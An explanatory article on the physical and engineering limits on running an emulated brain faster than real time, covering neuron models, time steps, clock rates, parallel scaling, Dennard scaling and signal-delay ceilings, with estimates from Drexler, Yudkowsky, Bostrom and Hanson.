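# Physical limits on how much faster than real time an emulated brain could run

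## What running an emulated brain faster than real time means

A brain emulation is a computer model detailed enough to reproduce what a particular brain does. This definition doesn't specify a speed. A machine might take an hour to emulate one second of brain activity, or it might emulate an hour of activity in one second. In *Whole Brain Emulation*, an early roadmap for the field, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) count an emulation as successful if it behaves like the original, "possibly with a speed difference". How much faster than real time an emulation could run depends on physics and computer engineering, chiefly on how quickly signals cross the machine, how much of the work has to happen in sequence, how fast circuits switch and how much heat they give off.

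### Neurons, spikes and delays

The human brain has about 86 billion neurons, cells that send and receive signals. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) gives the textbook account of how neurons signal. A neuron receives input through branching extensions called dendrites. Pumps in its membrane maintain a voltage across the membrane. When input drives that voltage past a threshold, channels in the membrane open, ions flow in and the voltage briefly jumps. This jump, called a spike, travels down a long fibre, the axon, to the synapses, where the neuron contacts other neurons. There it can trigger the release of chemicals that slightly raise or lower the next neuron's voltage. Modellers usually express the size of this effect as one number, the synaptic weight. Weights change with the history of activity on both sides of the synapse, a process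 called plasticity.

The conduction delay is the time a spike takes to travel along the axon, and it is longer for longer fibres. Most models add the time for crossing the synapse and use a single combined delay for each connection. The shortest delay in a model is called its minimum delay. A spike cannot affect any other neuron until that much biological time has passed, so a computer that spreads the model over many processors can use the interval to deliver messages between them.

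Most of the work in running an emulated brain is delivering spikes to neurons. The delivery of one spike to one receiving neuron through one synapse is called a synaptic event. *Constructive community race* (Senk, Kurth and colleagues, 2025) reports that ten seconds of activity in a model of the tissue under one square millimetre of cortex contain about 2.5 million spikes and 9.6 billion synaptic events, which is nearly 4,000 deliveries per spike.

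### How much detail a model keeps

An emulation has to reproduce the brain's internal processes as well as its output. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, illustrate this with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model may copy the writer's style well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary omits, it will probably invent one. An emulation of the writer's brain would retrieve the memory or report that there is none. An emulation can't be expected to match the original spike for spike, since brains are noisy and possibly chaotic. Sandberg and Bostrom require only that its behaviour fall within the range that the original might have shown under the same noise.

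The coarsest description in common use for this purpose is the point neuron, which shrinks the whole cell to a single voltage. Its usual form is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron:

τ dV/dt = (V_rest − V) + g

The voltage V leaks back towards its resting value with time constant τ, while the synaptic input g pushes it away. When V reaches the threshold, the neuron spikes, resets and stays silent for a short refractory period. *Specific, cumulative and reversible odour learning in a whole-brain connectome model* (2026) lists the values in a widely used fruit-fly model: rest at −52 mV, threshold at −45 mV, τ of 20 ms, a refractory period of 2.2 ms and a delay of 1.8 ms on every connection. Each synapse in a connection adds or subtracts 0.275 mV of input, which fades within a few milliseconds. *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (2026), which uses the same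 equations, reports that a single spike needs roughly 160 synapses onto a neuron to make it fire, because V responds slowly and g fades fast.

More detailed models divide the neuron into compartments along its branches, each with its own voltage and ion channels. Still finer models track the concentrations of chemicals and proteins inside the cell, and then single molecules. Sandberg and Bostrom list eleven levels, from abstract modules down to quantum interactions. In an informal poll at their 2007 workshop, most participants thought emulation would need a level somewhere between spiking networks and chemical concentrations. Zanichelli and colleagues accept point neurons as the minimum level of detail for a "minimal brain emulation", provided that the model also includes nearly all the neurons, accurate wiring and a diversity of cell types.

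Nobody knows which level of detail is enough for a faithful emulation. Carlsmith lists signals that the basic picture omits, including diffusing neuropeptides, direct electrical junctions between cells and the possible contribution of glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells. Each level has its own time scale, and finer models generally need shorter time steps and more arithmetic per step, so a speed measured on point neurons tends to overstate how fast a faithful emulation would run.

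As of late 2026, researchers run complete fruit-fly wiring diagrams as networks of point neurons, some with simulated bodies. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) simulated a human-sized network of 86 billion point neurons and 100 trillion synapses, but drew the individual connections at random from statistics based on brain scans. No one has emulated a particular human, and the largest piece of human brain mapped at the level of synapses is about a cubic millimetre, 0.00007% of the whole.

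Even the fly models fall short of emulation. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, points out that a wiring diagram gives the number of synapses between two neurons but not the synapses' exact strength or delay, or the cells' electrical properties. In place of this missing information, the basic fly model gives every neuron the same parameters. Smaller nervous systems are also hard to emulate. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and a leading simulation reviewed in *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) includes 136 of them.

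### The speed factor

Biological time is the stretch of brain activity that a model covers, and wall-clock time is what an outside clock shows while the machine does the work. The speed factor is the first divided by the second:

speed factor = biological time / wall-clock time

An emulated brain with a speed factor of 100 runs a hundred times faster than real time, and one with a speed factor of 0.1 takes ten seconds to emulate each second of brain activity. Simulation papers mostly report the inverse, the real-time factor, so a smaller number means a faster simulation. A real-time factor of 0.05, for example, is a speed factor of 20. Senk and colleagues warn against confusing speed with "speedup", which is the wall-clock time on one processor divided by the time on many. A program that takes 1,000 seconds per second of activity on one processor and 10 seconds on many has a speedup of 100,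 but it still runs at a tenth of real-time speed.

An emulation's speed factor depends on the model, the machine and what the emulated brain is doing. *FPGAFly* (Ye, 2026) fitted a model of a male fruit fly's central nervous system, with 166,700 point neurons, onto one inexpensive FPGA, a chip whose circuits the user can reconfigure. With images of handwritten digits as visual input, 100 ms of fly activity took 86.83 ms on average, a speed factor of 1.15. A sustained all-white image made more neurons fire, so the same 100 ms took 108.12 ms, a speed factor of 0.92. In Ye's comparison of other fly-brain runs, ordinary software reached speed factors of about 0.07 to 0.23, and twelve of Intel's Loihi 2 chips, designed for spiking networks, ranged from 0.17 to 18.5 depending on activity.

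Accuracy matters as much as activity when comparing speed factors, and the comparison means little unless the models meet the same standard. To fit the chip's memory, Ye stored each neuron's state in 24 bits instead of 41. Only about 42% of spikes then matched the uncompressed version exactly, although the population's overall activity stayed almost the same, with correlations above 0.99. That is probably accurate enough for studying the network's overall dynamics, but it may not be enough to preserve an individual's memories.

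### One fast mind or many copies

A thousand copies of an emulation, each running at speed factor 1, together accumulate a thousand years of experience every calendar year. But each copy lives through only one of those years and needs a month to finish a month-long train of thought. A single emulation at speed factor 1,000 can finish the same train of thought in about 43 minutes.

Running more copies of an emulated brain is easier than running one copy faster. Copies exchange no spikes with each other, so doubling the hardware doubles the number of copies without slowing any of them, as long as there is enough money and electricity. Making one copy faster means dividing a single brain among more processors, which must exchange its spikes in less and less time as the speed rises. A total such as "a thousand brain-years per year" therefore doesn't show how fast any one mind runs.

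### The time budget for one step

A digital simulation advances in time steps, often of 0.1 ms of biological time. In each step the machine updates every neuron, finds those that have crossed the firing threshold, sends out their spikes and delivers the earlier spikes that are now due. The speed factor determines how much real time the machine has to complete each step.

| Speed factor | Wall-clock time for one 0.1 ms step | Ticks of a 3 GHz processor clock in that time | Biological time covered in one day |
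|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 microseconds | 300,000 | 1 day |
| 100 | 1 microsecond | 3,000 | 100 days |
| 10,000 | 10 nanoseconds | 30 | 27 years |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1 nanosecond | 0.3 | about 2,700 years |

Digital circuits advance in clock ticks. At the speed in the last row, a whole time step has to fit into less than one tick of a fast present-day processor. Much lower speeds are already difficult for existing designs. Ye's chip ticks 80 million times a second, which leaves 8,000 ticks per time step at speed factor 1. It updates at most 42 neurons at once, so updating all 166,700 takes nearly 4,000 ticks. Even if no neuron fired, the chip could not run much faster than twice real time.

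A bigger chip, or several chips, could update more neurons at once, but sending messages between the parts then becomes the difficulty. Latency is the time a message takes to arrive, however small it is. Extra cables raise the bandwidth, the amount of data that can flow per second, but do not reduce latency. On LineShine, the Chinese supercomputer that Feng and colleagues used, a message takes 1.07 microseconds to make a single hop through the network. At speed factor 100, an entire time step lasts only 1 microsecond. Conduction delays allow more time. In the fly model, a spike is due 18 steps after it is sent, so its message has 18 microseconds to arrive. That time shrinks in proportion as the speed factor rises, because the emulation has to run through the delays faster too.

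### Why more processors stop helping

Suppose ten processors simulate a million neurons and need ten seconds for each second of activity. Adding ninety processors could make the simulation faster or let it include more neurons. Strong scaling divides the same million neurons among all hundred processors. If the division were perfect, each second of activity would take one second to simulate, and the speed factor would rise from 0.1 to 1. Weak scaling enlarges the network to ten million neurons, so each processor has as much work as before. Even with perfect weak scaling, the speed factor stays at 0.1.

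Feng and colleagues measured both weak and strong scaling. For weak scaling, they went from 144 computers ("nodes") to 18,432 and enlarged the network to match. The computing time stayed between 2,867 and 2,930 seconds, and efficiency was 91%. For strong scaling, they kept the network fixed at half a brain and spread it over more nodes. Four times the nodes made it run about 3.7 times faster, an efficiency of 93%. Eight times the nodes made it only about 5.7 times faster, an efficiency of 71%, so the last doubling increased the speed by only about half. Up to that point, the nodes had exchanged most of their messages while calculating. After the last doubling, each node had too little calculation left to cover the time spent waiting for messages.

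Amdahl's law, after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, puts a ceiling on strong scaling. If N processors can share a fraction p of a program's work and the rest has to run in sequence, then

speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/N)

If 99% of the work can be divided among processors, a thousand processors give a speedup of 91, and no number of processors gives more than 100. The actual speedup can be lower, because Amdahl's law assumes that the sequential part takes the same time however many processors are used. In a brain simulation, much of that part is communication and synchronisation, when all processors wait for the slowest before continuing, and this wait tends to grow as processors are added.

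If every 0.1 ms step of simulated time includes one microsecond of waiting that extra hardware can't remove, the emulation's speed factor stays below 100. To go faster, engineers would have to shorten the wait, synchronise less often, compute several steps at once or stop using time steps.

Estimates of attainable speed factors range from below one to many millions, largely because they rest on different kinds of evidence. The simplest argument compares the speed of neurons with that of transistors. Theorists derive limits from signal delays, the sequential dependence of time steps, thermodynamics and quantum mechanics. Measurements come from benchmarks on a small cortical circuit, supercomputer runs of brain-sized networks, and analogue electronic, superconducting and photonic hardware that imitates neurons directly. Design studies give estimates for machines that nobody has built. Other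 evidence comes from experiments that connect a simulated brain to a body and a world, and from scenario studies of what fast emulated researchers could get done.

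## Arguments from the speed of neurons, transistors and clocks

Most neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, and axons carry their spikes at 0.5 to 120 metres per second. Transistors switch billions of times a second, and signals in circuits travel at a large fraction of the speed of light. Electronics is about a million or more times faster in both respects, and many writers have concluded that a mind running on chips could think about a million times faster than a human.

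### The million-fold argument

Eric Drexler compared the speeds of neurons and electronics in *Engines of Creation* (1986), a popular book about molecular machinery. Synapses respond in thousandths of a second, and experimental electronic switches of the time were about a hundred million times faster. But electronic signals travelled only about a million times faster than nerve signals. Drexler used the smaller ratio to estimate how much faster a brain-like machine could run, because the speed of the signals between its parts would limit it.

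Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, gave a fuller version in a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). The fastest observed neurons fire 1,000 times a second, and the fastest axons conduct at 150 metres per second, about one two-millionth of the speed of light. Yudkowsky also notes that each synaptic operation gives off more than a million times the theoretical minimum heat for an irreversible operation on one bit. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so a machine that did a million times as many operations per second would use 20 megawatts, and give off that much heat, unless each operation took less energy.

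From these figures Yudkowsky concludes that physics permits a brain to run a million times as fast as a human one without shrinking it, cooling it or using reversible or quantum computing. Such a mind would experience a subjective year every 31 seconds and a millennium in eight and a half hours. Yudkowsky credits the term "weak superintelligence", for a mind that thinks like a human but much faster, to the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge. He argues only that such a speed is physically possible, and gives no design for the machine in the chapter.

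Yudkowsky briefly repeated the argument in a December 2008 blog post, *True Sources of Disagreement*, and explained why he cared about speed in particular. In his view, a century of work by a team of one hundred can't be compressed into a single year by hiring a hundred times as many people.

In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked when computers would match the brain's total processing power, a measure on which many moderately fast processors are as good as a few very fast ones. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) treats speed as an advantage in its own right. In a passage that AI Impacts reproduces in *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*, he compares neurons, which fire at a peak rate of about 200 Hz (times a second), with a 2 GHz microprocessor, a gap of seven orders of magnitude. He adds that anything the brain does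 in under a second can't involve much more than a hundred sequential operations, because neurons are so slow. If he is right, a fast machine would have only a short sequence of operations to run for each of these tasks.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares lowered the figure in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and explained it in an online supplement, *How smart could a superintelligence get?* They suppose that transistors switch a billion times a second, fast neurons fire a hundred times a second, and doing the work of one spike takes 1,000 sequential transistor operations. A digital mind would then still think 10,000 times faster than a human.

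Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge in the supplement that this calculation covers only the information that a spike passes on, and leaves out the computation that determines whether a neuron fires. They know of no agreed figure for that computation, though they would be surprised if the shortest possible chain took well over a thousand transistor flips. They also say that they are estimating how fast "human-style thinking" could go in principle, on any suitable circuitry, rather than predicting what it would take to simulate a biological neuron in full. An emulation is more constrained, since it has to reproduce what a particular brain does.

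### Hanson's top cheap speed

In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson forecasts a society of emulated minds, which he calls ems. In one passage, *Scales*, he estimates their "top cheap speed", the highest speed at which the cost of running an em is still nearly proportional to its speed.

Cost can stay proportional to speed because the brain works in parallel. Twice as many circuits, each updating half as many neurons, can run the em twice as fast, so the cost per subjective year stays the same. This works until each circuit updates only one neuron. After that, more speed requires either faster circuits or splitting the work of one neuron among several circuits, and the cost per subjective year starts to rise.

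In *Time flies when robots rule the earth*, Grace (2015) explains Hanson's reasoning that an em running twice as fast needs about twice the computing power but no more memory. Slowing an em down therefore saves money only until memory becomes the main expense. Hanson used estimates of the brain's memory and computing capacity to put the slowest worthwhile speed somewhere between a hundred-trillionth and a millionth of human speed.

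Hanson estimates the upper end of emulation speed in two ways. The first uses signal speed. Signals on circuit boards travel at about half the speed of light, which is between one million and 300 million times faster than signals in nerve fibres. If signal delay were the only limit, an emulation in a machine the size of a brain could run faster than the brain by the same factor, and a smaller machine could run proportionally faster still. The second uses computing time. Real neurons usually take at least 20 milliseconds to react, while the fastest electronic circuits Hanson cites switch in 1.5 trillionths of a second. If a parallel program could work out a neuron's firing in 10,000 of these circuit cycles, the emulation would run about a million times faster than the brain. Hanson thinks this is feasible because quite complex parallel programs can run in 10,000 cycles. In a blog post, *Fast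 Em Bosses*, he suggests that cost rises in proportion to speed up to perhaps a million times human speed, then rises faster than speed up to a maximum of perhaps a billion times.

Hanson adds the condition that energy and cooling must be cheap enough to make the fastest circuits profitable. Switching in 1.5 trillionths of a second corresponds to about 670 GHz, more than a hundred times the clock rate of the fastest desktop processors. If the circuits ran at 5 GHz instead, the same 10,000 cycles would take 2 microseconds, and the speed factor would drop from a million to 10,000.

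| Version | Speed in the brain | Speed in the machine | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, 2008, signals | 150 m/s | speed of light | 2 million |
| Bostrom, 2014, switching | 200 Hz | 2 GHz | 10 million |
| Hanson, 2016, signals | 0.5 to 120 m/s | half the speed of light | 1 million to 300 million |
| Hanson, 2016, computation | 20 ms to react | 10,000 cycles of 1.5 trillionths of a second | about 1 million |
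| Hanson's computation at a 5 GHz clock | 20 ms to react | 10,000 cycles of 0.2 billionths of a second | 10,000 |
| Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025 | 100 Hz | 1 GHz, 1,000 operations per spike | 10,000 |

### Clock cycles in a time step

These ratios differ partly because they use different firing rates, and the choice of rate has little to do with how fast an emulation can run. The versions above use peak rates of 100 to 1,000 spikes a second, but AI Impacts estimates that an average human neuron fires only about 0.1 to 2 times a second. If Bostrom had used an average of one spike a second, his ratio for the same machine would have been two billion instead of ten million.

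An emulation can't rest between spikes. A neuron that stays silent for ten seconds is still receiving input, and its voltage rises and falls the whole time. The machine has to follow that voltage closely enough to get the moment of the next spike right, which is why simulations advance in steps of about 0.1 ms. The relevant comparison is therefore between the clock rate and the rate of time steps:

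speed factor = (clock rate × time step) / (clock cycles needed per step)

An emulation that runs on a 5 GHz processor and advances in steps of 0.1 ms of simulated time has 500,000 clock cycles per step when it runs in real time. It has 50 cycles per step at 10,000 times real time and half a cycle at a million times, which is too short for a conventional digital circuit to do anything.

Hanson's computation fits this formula. His 20 ms reaction time contains 200 steps of 0.1 ms, so 10,000 cycles per reaction comes to 50 cycles per step. Yudkowsky and Soares assume a hundred spikes a second, which puts 10 ms, or 100 steps, between spikes. Their 1,000 operations per interval therefore come to only ten per step. But they also allow a full nanosecond for each transistor flip, whereas a logic gate in a modern chip takes closer to a hundredth of that.

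The time step also weakens the case for fast emulation based on Bostrom's hundred-operation rule. One second of thought may involve only a hundred neural operations in sequence, but simulating it with 0.1 ms steps takes 10,000 steps, each dependent on the one before. A program that does the same thinking by other means could skip most of these steps, while an emulation could skip some. For simple model neurons, a formula gives the decay of the voltage between inputs, so the program needs to update a neuron only when a spike arrives. With 100 trillion synapses shared among 86 billion neurons, and an average of one spike a second, about a thousand spikes reach each neuron every second. That is a tenth of the number of time steps, which is a modest saving. More detailed models, with branches and ion channels, often use steps of 0.025 ms, which at speed factor 10,000 leaves 12.5 cycles of a 5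 GHz clock per step.

### Why a clock cycle is not a neuron update

Even the simplest spiking neuron model needs several operations in sequence for each 0.1 ms step. The circuit multiplies the voltage by a decay factor, adds the synaptic input, compares the result with the threshold and, if the neuron has fired, resets it. On a desktop processor, each floating-point multiplication or addition takes about four cycles, and the next operation has to wait for the result. The whole update takes roughly 10 to 15 cycles if the numbers are already loaded. Fetching them from the processor's nearest cache, a small store of fast memory, adds about five cycles, while fetching them from main memory adds several hundred.

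Fifty cycles per step is therefore enough for one neuron's arithmetic, but a single access to main memory takes several times that long. In ordinary use, processors stay fast by overlapping many independent operations while they wait for data. Overlapping lets one circuit handle more neurons but doesn't make any neuron's update finish sooner.

Ege Erdil raised the same difficulty about AI systems in *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* (2024). His example, the A100, is a graphics processor widely used for AI that runs at about 1.4 billion cycles a second. Reading from its nearest cache takes around 30 cycles, and reading from the next level takes 200 to 350. Including the overhead of starting a calculation, a matrix multiplication takes at least about 4.5 microseconds, or more than 6,000 cycles. To use most of its arithmetic capacity, the chip needs about 100 microseconds per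 multiplication. On this chip, a brain simulation that performed one matrix multiplication for each 0.1 ms step of simulated time could run at most about 22 times as fast as real time, or about as fast as real time if it had to use most of the chip's arithmetic capacity.

These delays come from the design of general-purpose chips. Groq and Cerebras have built processors that keep a model's data in memory beside the arithmetic units. These processors have run large language models at more than a thousand words or word-fragments a second, whereas Erdil calculated a ceiling of about 50 for graphics processors. *LLMs can be faster* (2025) draws on such demonstrations to argue that no law of nature limits thought to human speed. The comparison of neurons with transistors is good evidence for that claim but poor evidence for any particular speedup, because the speedup depends on how many clock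 cycles each step of the emulation takes, which nobody has measured for a human brain.

### Communication and dedicated circuits

Updating neurons is the smaller part of the work of emulating a brain. A commenter on Yudkowsky's 2008 post *True Sources of Disagreement* objected that comparing firing rates with clock speeds ignores memory. A processor has to fit its working data into a small cache or fetch them from another chip, while neurons store theirs locally. The commenter also suggested treating neurons as small computers and spikes as messages between them. In that case, a spike corresponds to something much larger than a clock tick.

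An emulation of a whole human brain with 100 trillion synapses must handle 10 billion synaptic events in every 0.1 ms step if neurons spike once per second on average. At speed factor 10,000, a 5 GHz machine has 50 cycles for each step, so it must complete 200 million deliveries per cycle. For each delivery, it must look up a synaptic weight and add it to the input of the right neuron, which may be at the far end of the machine. Conventional networks are much too slow to carry messages that far in time. On the LineShine supercomputer, a single hop takes 1.07 microseconds, which is more than 5,000 cycles.

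The usual reply is that the brain's wiring could be built into the hardware. Hanson's *The Age of Em* has emulations running on highly parallel, specialised hardware. A commenter under Erdil's post, an engineer who works on AI accelerators, sketched such a machine, in which every connection has its own multiply-and-add unit, so no unit has to wait its turn or fetch a weight from elsewhere. Built this way, a language model with 175 billion connections would need about 310,000 times as much silicon as one H100, the A100's successor. If each unit did one operation per tick and the brain ran at the equivalent of one or two thousand ticks a second, the machine would be one to two million times faster than the brain.

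Erdil answered that so much silicon can't share a fast clock. He estimated that a machine with 10^15 units, a plausible number for a brain, would cover about two square kilometres. Even at the speed of light, a clock signal would take long enough to cross the machine to limit the clock to about 300 kHz, only a few hundred times the brain's supposed thousand ticks a second. The engineer replied that nobody would build the machine with one clock. Modern chips already contain regions with separate clocks, and a large machine could consist of thousands of chips, each ticking at full speed and exchanging messages over optical links. Messages would then take more ticks to travel longer distances, but the ticks would stay short.

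The engineer is right that an emulation doesn't need a central clock. A brain has none, and a circuit that emulates a neuron needs only to receive its spikes in time. But as Erdil replied, separate clocks don't shorten the time signals take to travel, so a computation that needs a distant result waits just as long. The engineer's calculation allows one metre of cable for a chain of 187 neural stages, from seeing something to moving a limb, which is about 5 millimetres per stage. Nobody could keep every stage that close to the next in a machine covering square kilometres.

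The engineer's more careful estimate also allows ten cycles for each stage. It spreads 299 ms of brain time over the 187 stages, or about 1.6 ms per stage, which gives the million-fold figure at 6.25 GHz. If the circuit instead needs ten cycles for every 0.1 ms step, the same hardware reaches about 62,500 times real time. This still shows that dedicated circuits could in principle get well beyond the limits of general-purpose processors, but it assumes that every spike arrives without delaying the next step, which is the hardest part of the problem.

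The engineer expected nobody to build such a machine for AI, because slower systems that share hardware among many tasks earn more from the same silicon and power. Jacob Cannell, an AI researcher, has made a similar argument about biology. In a passage quoted by a commenter under *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, he concludes that the brain is a million times slower than digital computers but that its slowness is probably efficient. If so, the gap in switching speed results from a tradeoff in which evolution used a small energy budget to run a great many slow parts. An emulation could be built with a different tradeoff, but somebody would have to pay for the power and remove the heat.

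### Why clock rates stopped rising

For about thirty years, anyone who wanted a faster clock could simply wait. In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM worked out what happens when engineers shrink a transistor's dimensions and its voltages by the same factor, κ. The electric fields inside stay the same, so the device still works, and its other properties change as follows:

| Property | Change when dimensions and voltages shrink by κ |
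|---|---|
| Current (I) and capacitance (C) | divided by κ |
| Switching delay (CV/I) | divided by κ |
| Power per transistor (VI) | divided by κ² |
| Transistors per unit of area | multiplied by κ² |
| Power per unit of area | unchanged |

Capacitance is the charge a transistor must move per volt to switch. A typical new generation of chips had a scaling factor κ of about 1.4, so it packed twice as many transistors into the same area and each switched 1.4 times as fast, while the chip ran no hotter. Designers gained further speed by doing less work in each clock cycle. Intel's fastest processors went from 33 MHz in 1990 to 3.8 GHz in 2004, a 115-fold increase.

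The scaling broke down because of the threshold voltage, the voltage at which a transistor turns on. To keep a transistor fast on a lower supply voltage, engineers have to lower its threshold as well. But a transistor below its threshold is never completely off. Some electrons have enough thermal energy to get through anyway, and this leakage current grows exponentially as the threshold falls:

leakage ∝ 10^(−V_th / S)

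Here V_th is the threshold voltage, and S is at least 60 millivolts at room temperature in a conventional transistor. In practice S is often nearer 100 millivolts, so lowering the threshold by 200 millivolts multiplies the leakage about a hundredfold. Meanwhile, the insulating layer under the transistor's control electrode had become thin enough, at about five atoms, for electrons to tunnel through.

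By the mid-2000s leakage made up a large share of a chip's power, and manufacturers stopped lowering the voltage much below one volt. Shrinking transistors then no longer kept the heat per unit area constant. The power a transistor uses in switching is proportional to CV²f, where C is its capacitance, V is the voltage and f is the clock rate. If V stays fixed while C falls and f rises by a factor of κ, each transistor uses as much power as before, but κ² times as many fit in the same area. With a κ of 1.4, heat per square millimetre doubles in every generation. Chips already produced nearly as much heat as a fan could remove, so manufacturers held the clock rate down and used the extra transistors for more processor cores.

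Drexler's million-fold estimate looked much closer to ordinary engineering when he made it than it does now, because clock speeds have grown far more slowly since 2004. Intel cancelled a planned 4 GHz Pentium 4 that year. Twenty years later, its fastest desktop processor, the Core i9-14900KS, reached 6.2 GHz in short bursts, and hobbyists have pushed similar chips just past 9 GHz by cooling them with liquid helium. If clock speeds had kept growing as they did from 1990 to 2004, they would have passed 3,000 GHz by 2024. An emulation running a million times faster than real time would then have had about 300 clock cycles for each 0.1 ms step, enough for a simple neuron update.

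Individual transistors, like the circuits in Hanson's estimate, can switch far faster than processor clocks tick. A clock cycle takes longer because a signal must pass through a chain of perhaps twenty logic gates and the wires between them before the next tick. Designers could shorten the chain, but billions of transistors switching that often would overheat the chip. Raising the clock speed of an existing design also usually means raising the voltage. Because power depends on V²f, where V is voltage and f is clock frequency, power then grows roughly with the cube of the clock speed.

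Single-thread performance, the speed at which one processor core runs one sequence of instructions, has kept improving more than clock rates have. John Hennessy and David Patterson's textbook *Computer Architecture* puts its growth at 52% a year from 1986 to 2003, 23% until 2011, 12% until 2015 and about 3.5% in the next few years. Growth has picked up since, at least in some product lines. Apple's M5 processor of 2025 scores about 80% higher than the M1 of 2020 on Geekbench 6, a common test of single-core speed, which is a gain of 12 or 13% a year. Around half of the gain comes from a clock that is about 40% faster.

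Most of the rest comes from cores that find independent instructions in a program and carry out more of them per tick. This helps a core that updates many neurons, since their updates within a step don't depend on one another. It does little for the chain of operations inside a single update, where each result feeds the next, and that chain limits the speed once every neuron has its own circuit. The clock rate matters more for such a circuit. Between 2004 and 2024, the clock rate of Intel's fastest desktop processors rose by about 2.5% a year. At that pace, a further hundredfold increase would take nearly two centuries.

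## Theory of signal delays and the speed of light

A faster clock doesn't help a processor that is waiting for spikes from elsewhere in the machine. Each wait lasts longer the farther the spikes have to travel, and no signal travels faster than light. How often the processor has to wait depends on the signal delays in the brain being emulated.

### Lookahead

Suppose processors A and B each simulate half of a brain, and every connection between the halves has a delay of at least 1 ms. Both have reached biological time T and exchanged all the spikes fired up to then. A spike that a neuron in A fires after T can't affect B before T + 1 ms, so B already has all the input from A that it needs to simulate the next millisecond. The same is true in the other direction, so both processors can simulate that millisecond without communicating.

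Neither processor can safely simulate past T + 1 ms without a message from the other. A neuron in A may have fired just after T, and if B continued without that spike, its neurons would miss an input they would have received in the real brain. The processors therefore have to communicate at least once per minimum delay. Even if no neuron in A fired, B needs a message confirming that.

The lookahead of one part of a simulation is how far it can safely advance on its own. The term comes from parallel discrete-event simulation, which divides models of systems such as road traffic or computer networks among many processors. Andelfinger and Cai (2022), in *Advanced Tutorial*, formally define a part's lookahead as l if, having reached time t, it is guaranteed to affect no other part before t + l. They add that spiking-network simulators typically use one window for the whole machine, which gives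 exact results if the window is shorter than every synaptic delay.

In *Exploiting network topology in brain-scale simulations of spiking neural networks* (2026), Lober, Diesmann and Kunkel credit the minimum-delay rule to *Advancing the Boundaries of High-Connectivity Network Simulation with Distributed Computing* (2005), by Morrison, Mehring and colleagues. NEURON, a widely used simulator of detailed neurons, follows the same rule. Each processor works through an interval equal to the shortest delay between processors (*Parallel network simulations with NEURON*, 2006). Delays between neurons on the same processor don't affect this interval, so programmers can lengthen it by putting closely connected neurons on the same processor, as Lober and colleagues did with whole areas of cortex.

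A single window for the whole machine can be very wasteful. Magalhães, Sterling and colleagues (2019), in *Fully-Asynchronous Cache-Efficient Simulation of Detailed Neural Networks*, examined a model of 219,247 neurons from rodent cortex, with delays of up to about 7 ms. About 0.13% of its synapses had a delay of 0.1 ms, and these forced every processor to communicate every 0.1 ms.

Magalhães and colleagues instead let each neuron advance as far as its own inputs allowed. If signals take 1 ms from neuron A to neuron B and 5 ms from B to A, then A can run up to 5 ms ahead of B, and B up to 1 ms ahead of A. After a neuron fires, the neurons that receive its signals can run somewhat further ahead of it, because it can't fire again during its refractory period. On several computers working together, the method made simulations 15 to 40% faster.

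### How distance limits speed

Lookahead is a stretch of biological time, but messages take wall-clock time. Let d be the minimum delay between two processors, L the distance between them, c′ the speed of signals in the cable, and t the time a message spends in switches and software. Each message then takes L/c′ + t to arrive. B can't pass biological time T + d until it has A's spikes up to T, and A can't pass T + 2d until it has B's spikes up to T + d. Every d of biological time therefore costs at least one message time:

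speed factor ≤ d / (L/c′ + t)

If the delays differ in the two directions, d is their average. The limit exists only because spikes go both ways. If A sent spikes to B and received none back, A would never have to wait, and B could run at the same speed, a fixed time behind. Brain regions are connected in loops, directly or through other regions, so an emulation can't avoid the limit this way.

Signals in cable or fibre travel at about 200,000 km/s, two thirds of the speed of light in a vacuum, so they take about 5 nanoseconds to travel one metre. The table applies the formula to a chip 2 cm across, a rack 2 m tall and a hall 100 m long. The middle columns include only travel time. The last two columns add a handling time t of 10 nanoseconds on the chip and 1 microsecond in the rack and the hall, which is close to the 1.07 microseconds a single hop takes on LineShine.

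| Machine | Travel time | Ceiling from travel alone, d = 0.1 ms | Ceiling from travel alone, d = 1 ms | Ceiling with handling, d = 0.1 ms | Ceiling with handling, d = 1 ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip, 2 cm | 0.1 ns | 1,000,000 | 10,000,000 | 9,900 | 99,000 |
| Rack, 2 m | 10 ns | 10,000 | 100,000 | 99 | 990 |
| Hall, 100 m | 500 ns | 200 | 2,000 | 67 | 670 |

In the rack, signal travel accounts for only 1% of the message time, so faster switches would help far more than shorter cables. Kauth, Stadtmann and colleagues (2020) have proposed a lower-latency network for brain simulation. On the chip, the limits on speedup calculated from travel time alone are too high, because thin wires have high resistance and carry signals more slowly than cables do.

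Current simulations run far below all these ceilings. Lober and colleagues ran a test network of 128 areas, each with 130,000 neurons, on 128 nodes of the German supercomputer SuperMUC-NG. With a minimum delay of 0.1 ms and the conventional method of communication, one second of activity took 22.7 seconds to simulate, a speed factor of 0.044. The table's ceiling for a hall is about 1,500 times higher. On average, a node took 1.6 ms just to calculate 0.1 ms of activity, and then all the nodes had to wait for the slowest one. The formula leaves out this computing and waiting, so it gives only an upper limit on speed.

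The ceiling is also only as reliable as the value of d, which modellers sometimes choose for convenience. On the same hardware, the basic fruit-fly model, with a uniform delay of 1.8 ms, has a ceiling 18 times as high as that of a cortical model with a minimum delay of 0.1 ms. Much of that difference may come from modelling choices rather than from differences between the brains.

### A machine laid out like a brain

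If every processor communicates with every other in each window, the shortest delay in the emulated brain must be long enough for a signal to cross the longest distance in the machine. In a brain, longer delays go with longer distances. *Routing brain traffic through the von Neumann bottleneck* (2021) reports delays of a fraction of a millisecond between neurons a few micrometres apart and several milliseconds between brain regions. Engineers could preserve this pattern by arranging the machine's parts in the same relative positions as the tissue they emulate.

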